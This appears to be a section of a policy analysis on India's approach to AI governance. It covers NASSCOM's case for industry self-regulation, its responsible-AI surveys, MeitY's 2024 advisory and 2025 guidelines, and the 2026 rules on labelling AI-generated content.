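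The wait could be long. Brandon Mello of the AI company Genspark, who spoke at Bose's summit session, said that 95% of AI pilots never reach production and that only one in ten executives has the tools to measure the return. Mello sells AI products to businesses, so he has an interest in describing a problem his company can solve. NASSCOM's less bleak but still modest figure is that nearly a quarter of technology services companies had moved AI projects from pilot to production by June.

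Indian IT shares fell by about 23% in 2026 before the autumn results, then rose by a median of 5% after them. A major fear among investors was that AI would take business away from these firms, so this was not a dot-com-style bust, in which they would be selling because AI had failed to earn enough. TCS's AI revenue is some evidence that customers will pay for AI, but it is a weak test of Bose's forecast, which was about worldwide spending on chips and data centres.

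NASSCOM asked for a three-year AI scheme in November 2026, nine months after Bose said there was no major worry. It argued that AI is changing what clients want, how firms deliver it and how they charge for it, according to Business Standard's *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme, ESOP tax relief in Budget 2027* (2026). Firms have to pay for new technology and retraining while still serving existing clients. Trade associations ask for public money in good years too, so the request doesn't prove that the industry is in crisis. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the disruption will be brief and that firms can manage it on their own.

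NASSCOM treats the retraining problem more seriously in the proposal than Bose does in his interviews. It wants to link courses to supervised work on real projects, so that existing employees can move into new roles and new employees can get practical experience. It also says that smaller firms struggle to finance AI development, find specialists and release staff from current projects for training, and proposes shared technical facilities for them. Separately, NASSCOM asks for the salary limit for a tax incentive on new jobs to be raised from ₹25,000 to ₹100,000 a month, which would make entry-level technology roles eligible. The change would do less for the experienced testers and support staff whom Sharma described, unless another firm hires them.

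## Industry self-regulation and government rules in India

NASSCOM wants public money to help firms adopt AI, but it has mostly asked the government to hold back on regulating it. Little is on record about Bose's own views on regulation. His speaker profiles, including Foundry's, describe him as an advocate of self-governance but do not make clear whether he wants it instead of law or alongside it.

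When Deccan Chronicle asked Bose in a 2026 interview what the government's role should be, he said it should be an "ecosystem enabler" and praised the IndiaAI Mission, the government's ₹10,000 crore (₹100 billion) AI programme. He also said that "policies must remain adaptive" because AI changes so quickly. He said this directly after talking about training programmes, and nobody had asked him about regulation, so he may have been talking about education policy rather than arguing against an AI law.

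Debjani Ghosh, then NASSCOM's president, was blunter than Bose, warning in February 2024 against focusing too much on regulation, according to CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth*. A month earlier, however, NASSCOM's chairperson, Rajesh Nambiar, had said that dealing with deepfakes would take both regulation and cooperation within the industry, as reported in Rediff Money's *Deepfakes* (2024).

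The case for self-regulation in India depends on four claims: existing laws cover most of the harm AI can do, AI changes too fast for statutes to keep up, voluntary good practice builds trust, and companies will follow voluntary rules. The last claim matters most because the rules protect people only if companies follow them.

### Laws India already has

NASSCOM wants the government to rely on existing statutes, look for real gaps and amend particular laws before it considers a "horizontal" law, a single AI law for every sector. Nasscom Community's *Gen AI in India* (2025), a blog post that does not represent NASSCOM's official view, summarises a similar argument by the law firm Trilegal. India's criminal code, IT Act and Consumer Protection Act already cover impersonation, fraud and defamation, even when someone uses AI to commit them. Trilegal treats copyright infringement and easy access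 to dangerous information as new harms, but even for these it would try guidelines before amending a law.

This argument works well for fraud but less well for harms that victims can't see. In the invented lending example, the model wrongly refused a much larger share of good borrowers from villages than from towns. A villager sees only her own refusal, so even if some law entitled her to complain, she would need the lender's test results to show a pattern, and the Playbook tells the lender to keep those for risk assessors and auditors.

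It is also unsettled who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. Trilegal proposes that providers should be liable only if they fail to act after someone notifies them of harmful content. The blog post questions whether this can work for disinformation or defamation, which can spread before anyone complains.

In November 2022, NASSCOM and DSCI advised the telecom regulator that a law should define the product it covers rather than AI in general, because developers build AI for specific tasks and not as "general-purpose" systems. That reason has held up poorly, because ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, came out the same month. The advice may still be right, since a chatbot that drafts emails needs different rules from one that advises patients. But both may run on the same general-purpose model, and it is not obvious which sectoral regulator should be responsible for that model.

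### The speed of AI

Ghosh said governments can regulate "for the next five months" at best. She still wanted a governance framework, and she wanted regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, to become a normal part of regulation.

Her point is strongest against detailed technical rules. A statute that listed the risky models of 2023 would be useless by now. But a lender's duty to give people reasons for refusing them does not depend on how its model works. The Reserve Bank's guidance on model risk, which covers even some spreadsheets, can also outlast a technology.

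Voluntary guidance can go out of date too, and NASSCOM was slow to revise its 2023 Guidelines.

### Trust, targets and incentives

The third claim, that voluntary practice builds trust, has official support. In a January 2025 report, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) said that "self-governance" by industry could significantly increase trust in AI, as Mohanty notes in his paper on AI self-regulation for IIT Madras. Mohanty interviewed more than a dozen experts, all anonymously. He supports self-regulation, used to lead public policy for Google in India, and discloses that he consults for organisations that could benefit from his findings, so the problems he reports are stronger evidence than they would be from an opponent.

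Mohanty's interviewees disagreed about whether the voluntary rules should apply to models, applications or both. Some wanted self-regulation only for low-risk uses, where mistakes do less damage and companies can learn. Others wanted to extend it to high-risk uses, because companies' reputations are more at stake there and regulators could watch the results before deciding on a law. Under that approach, the people affected by high-risk systems would bear any harm that occurred while regulators watched.

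Companies also resist some of the work that matters most in India. Officials want them to look for bias by caste, religion and language, which general international principles don't cover well. Industry representatives told Mohanty that this requires deep local knowledge and changes to product plans, and they complained of "commitment fatigue" from too many voluntary frameworks. They also worried that publishing details of their systems, including in model cards, could expose trade secrets. These are real difficulties, but it is hard to build trust without telling outsiders how a system works or who it works badly for.

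Mohanty thinks self-regulation is unlikely to succeed without stronger incentives. The government could require voluntary commitments from companies that want public contracts or IndiaAI Mission grants, and investors could offer cloud credits to startups that sign up. The government requirement could work well for a supplier that depends on public contracts, but it would have little effect on a lender that never bids for one.

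Civil society groups are more sceptical of self-regulation. According to Mohanty, they consider it self-serving and doubt it will change harmful behaviour without accountability. They point to how companies already handle personal data and bias against marginalised groups. Many still see some use for voluntary rules, provided binding rules exist as well.

The threat of a law may influence companies more than any of these incentives. Mohanty describes a tacit understanding that the government will introduce binding rules if self-regulation fails, and he finds that companies feel more pressure from MeitY and the Reserve Bank than from the telecom department's engineering centre, which has less power over them. NASSCOM has even less power because it can't legislate. When it argues successfully against a new law, it also weakens the threat that gives companies a reason to follow its guidance.

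### What NASSCOM's surveys measure

NASSCOM's two surveys on responsible AI are the best available evidence on whether companies comply. For *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023*, it surveyed 535 senior executives, whom it recruited through a public call online and in person at industry events, including its own. People recruited this way probably care more about responsible AI than the average executive.

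Each executive placed their company at one of four levels:

- **Matured:** it has mature responsible AI practices and policies (29%).
- **Advancing:** it has taken formal steps towards adopting them (31%).
- **Exploring:** it has basic awareness but no formal strategy (29%).
- **Lagging:** it has no such practices (10%).

The executives then answered nine self-assessment questions drawn from NASSCOM's guidance, covering areas such as data protection, documentation, monitoring, explainability and liability. The survey included no outside check of the answers, and respondents could interpret "mature" quite differently. Only 55% of the companies that called themselves mature had an internal AI ethics board or committee.

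The second survey covered 574 executives in October and November 2025. NASSCOM presented it in January 2026, as reported by the news agency ANI in *60% of Indian Firms Confident in Scaling AI Responsibly, Says Nasscom* (2026). This is how the two compare:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mature practices, all companies | 29% | 30% |
| Large companies | 43% | 46% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 28% | 20% |
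| Startups | 19% | 16% |
| Formal steps or frameworks under way | 31% | 45% |
| Mature practices, banking and finance | 38% | 35% |
| Mature practices, healthcare | 21% | 18% |

ANI describes this as a clear improvement, which is true of companies putting formal frameworks in place. But the share with mature practices barely moved in two years, and it fell among smaller companies and startups. Those falls could easily be noise, especially since the 2023 survey included only 64 small and medium-sized companies. Still, there is no sign that smaller companies are catching up, even though free guidance should help them most.

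The 30% figure also depends on which companies took part. Large companies, which NASSCOM defined in 2023 as those with annual revenue above ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion), made up 39% of the 2023 sample. The 2025 percentages imply a similar or slightly higher share of large companies. If only one company in ten were large and the rest were startups, the 2025 rates would give an overall figure of 19%.

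Both surveys produced a "60%" headline, but the figures measure different things. Computer Weekly's *India firms warm to responsible AI* reported that 60% of Indian businesses had mature practices or had taken steps towards them, combining the top two levels of the 2023 survey. The nearest equivalent for 2025 is 75%. The 2025 headline figure covers only businesses confident that they can scale AI responsibly, nearly 60% of which have mature frameworks. The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices* reports this correctly. The headline on the ANI report misstates it as 60% of all firms being confident. That can't be correct, because only 30% of firms are mature and mature firms make up nearly 60% of the confident ones, so at most about half of all firms can be confident.

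Neither survey shows whether companies treat people better because of NASSCOM's guidance. To find that out, someone would have to test systems at a random sample of companies, including some that have never attended a NASSCOM event.

The 2023 survey offers some evidence in favour of binding rules, because companies felt most confident where the law was clearest. Executives were most confident about data protection, which 49% picked as a strength, and least confident about complying with regulation, which 59% picked as a weakness. NASSCOM found the first result logical because the rules on data protection are more mature and better defined than those on explainability, for example. In 2025, a fifth of businesses named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to responsible AI. A law could reduce that uncertainty if it were well written, but would add to it if it were vague.

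### From the 2024 advisory to the India AI Governance Guidelines

The government has caused some of the uncertainty. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory requiring companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models in India. MeitY also told them to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes, and to comply immediately.

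After sharp criticism, MeitY withdrew the advisory and on 15 March 2024 issued a new one without the permission requirement. The new advisory asks companies to test and label unproven models and to make sure the models do not enable unlawful content. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as India's operative national guidance until there is a bill. Mohanty cites it as an example of how the government can introduce self-regulation through an advisory. But few companies would see it as entirely voluntary, because the ministry had demanded immediate compliance two weeks earlier.

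The episode is one of the better arguments for NASSCOM's position. A sudden permission requirement is bad for startups, which can't wait for an official to approve each model. It is a weaker argument against legislation, because a bill would go through Parliament and give companies time to object.

From then on the government moved closer to the industry's view. In December 2024 it told Parliament's upper house that it wanted to encourage organisations to follow good practices voluntarily and that NASSCOM was working with industry on voluntary guidelines (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Abhishek Singh, the official who had launched NASSCOM's 2022 kit, said India did not share the EU's view of regulating AI through legislation "at this stage", as quoted in Manifest Media's *For AI in India, we don't feel the need for stringent regulations*. He wanted companies to concentrate on innovation rather than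 compliance.

A MeitY subcommittee had been working on the question since November 2023 and published its report in January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, which also commented on the Playbook. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to draft a framework based on existing laws, international developments and public feedback, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. MeitY released the resulting India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. DW identifies Mohanty as one of the lead authors, so the main Indian paper on AI self-regulation and the government's policy share an author.

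The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) set out seven principles and combine voluntary measures with a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of systems. An AI Governance Group and an expert committee handle strategy, while an AI Safety Institute handles testing and research. None of these bodies is a new AI regulator, and existing regulators, such as the Reserve Bank for banks, remain in charge of enforcement in their own sectors.

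NASSCOM welcomed India's AI governance guidelines. It said the statement that "a separate AI law is not needed at this stage" reflected its own position almost verbatim, according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025). It also claimed that the guidelines put into practice a model "the industry, led by Nasscom, has consistently proposed", quoted in The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025). NASSCOM made these statements as an institution, not through Bose.

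According to The Mainstream's *Nasscom says India's AI guidelines focus on coordination, not control* (2025), NASSCOM's reservations were about details of how much the voluntary commitments should cover, how sandboxes would work and where companies should report incidents. It proposed a single interface for reporting privacy, cybersecurity and safety problems. This is sensible because one failure can be all three, and a small company may not know which office to tell.

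NASSCOM also praised the plan to learn from actual incidents rather than regulate hypothetical harms. This depends on companies reporting their failures. The incident system is non-punitive, which should encourage honest reports, but a company that keeps quiet may still avoid bad publicity. Waiting for incidents also works poorly when the first one could be catastrophic. Even Mohanty expects that AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats will need binding rules. He sees no need yet for rules on superintelligence, because the risks are unclear and there is no tangible evidence of harm.

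*What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work*, published by Tech Policy Press, warns that responsible companies may bear the cost of compliance while irresponsible ones escape enforcement, and that dominant firms may shape the standards in their own favour. The article calls for clear audit rules and independent oversight of the audits. It also criticises the government for leaving complaints procedures entirely to the companies that deploy AI. NASSCOM's Playbook has the same weakness, and the government's framework, which closely follows the industry's proposals, does not fix it.

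### Binding rules on AI-generated content

Deepfakes are the main exception to the voluntary approach. In October 2025, two weeks before it released the guidelines, MeitY proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated content. A label would have to cover at least 10% of an image or video, and an audio clip would need a disclaimer for the first 10% of its length, according to BABL AI's *India's Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules on AI-Generated Content*.

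NASSCOM argued that the draft rules should target harmful or misleading content rather than everything an algorithm has altered, and it questioned whether the rules were technically feasible. Aryan reported in *AI content norms unimplementable* that the Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents online platforms, went further and called the draft "unimplementable". NASSCOM's first point is reasonable, since viewers don't need a warning that software has brightened a photo. But a rule limited to harmful content would require platforms to judge each item before labelling it, and deception they failed to spot would go unlabelled, which is when viewers most need the label.

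MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 as an amendment to the IT Rules for online platforms, and they took effect ten days later. Platforms must label AI-generated content prominently, and large social media platforms must ask users to declare it. MeitY dropped the 10% requirement and exempted routine editing, but it gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

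MeitY went from a draft to binding rules in under four months, within even Ghosh's five-month limit. It could move this quickly because it was amending rules under an existing law, which did not require a new act of Parliament. This supports NASSCOM's preference for targeted amendments but weakens the claim that government is too slow to regulate AI.

Making rules quickly carries its own risks, and people who distrust self-regulation may not trust MeitY either. On 30 March 2026 the ministry published another set of draft amendments to the IT Rules, which it presented as clarifications. The Global Network Initiative warned in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that they could expand censorship, weaken privacy and erode due process. Amnesty International called for their immediate withdrawal in its *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology*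 (2026). MeitY then proposed that labels on AI-generated visuals stay visible throughout. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, replied that platforms can lose control of content once users download and edit it, according to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*. It also complained of "consultation fatigue".

NASSCOM still prefers technical solutions. Ashish Aggarwal, its head of public policy, said in January 2026 that AI itself could prevent much of the harm it causes, and he saw a growing emphasis on "technology-led guardrails", according to The Week's *Tech an enabler future success will rely on strong base of trust* (2026). IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) reported that the head of IBM's Indian business praised the government in October for regulating without stifling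 innovation and investment. This approval is unsurprising because IBM sells AI and helped write NASSCOM's 2022 kit. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported that experts called the same month for India-specific rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks.

The labelling rules do not help a villager who is refused a loan because of a faulty model. She has to rely on the Reserve Bank's supervision of her lender, general laws not written with such models in mind, and whatever complaints procedure the lender has chosen to set up.
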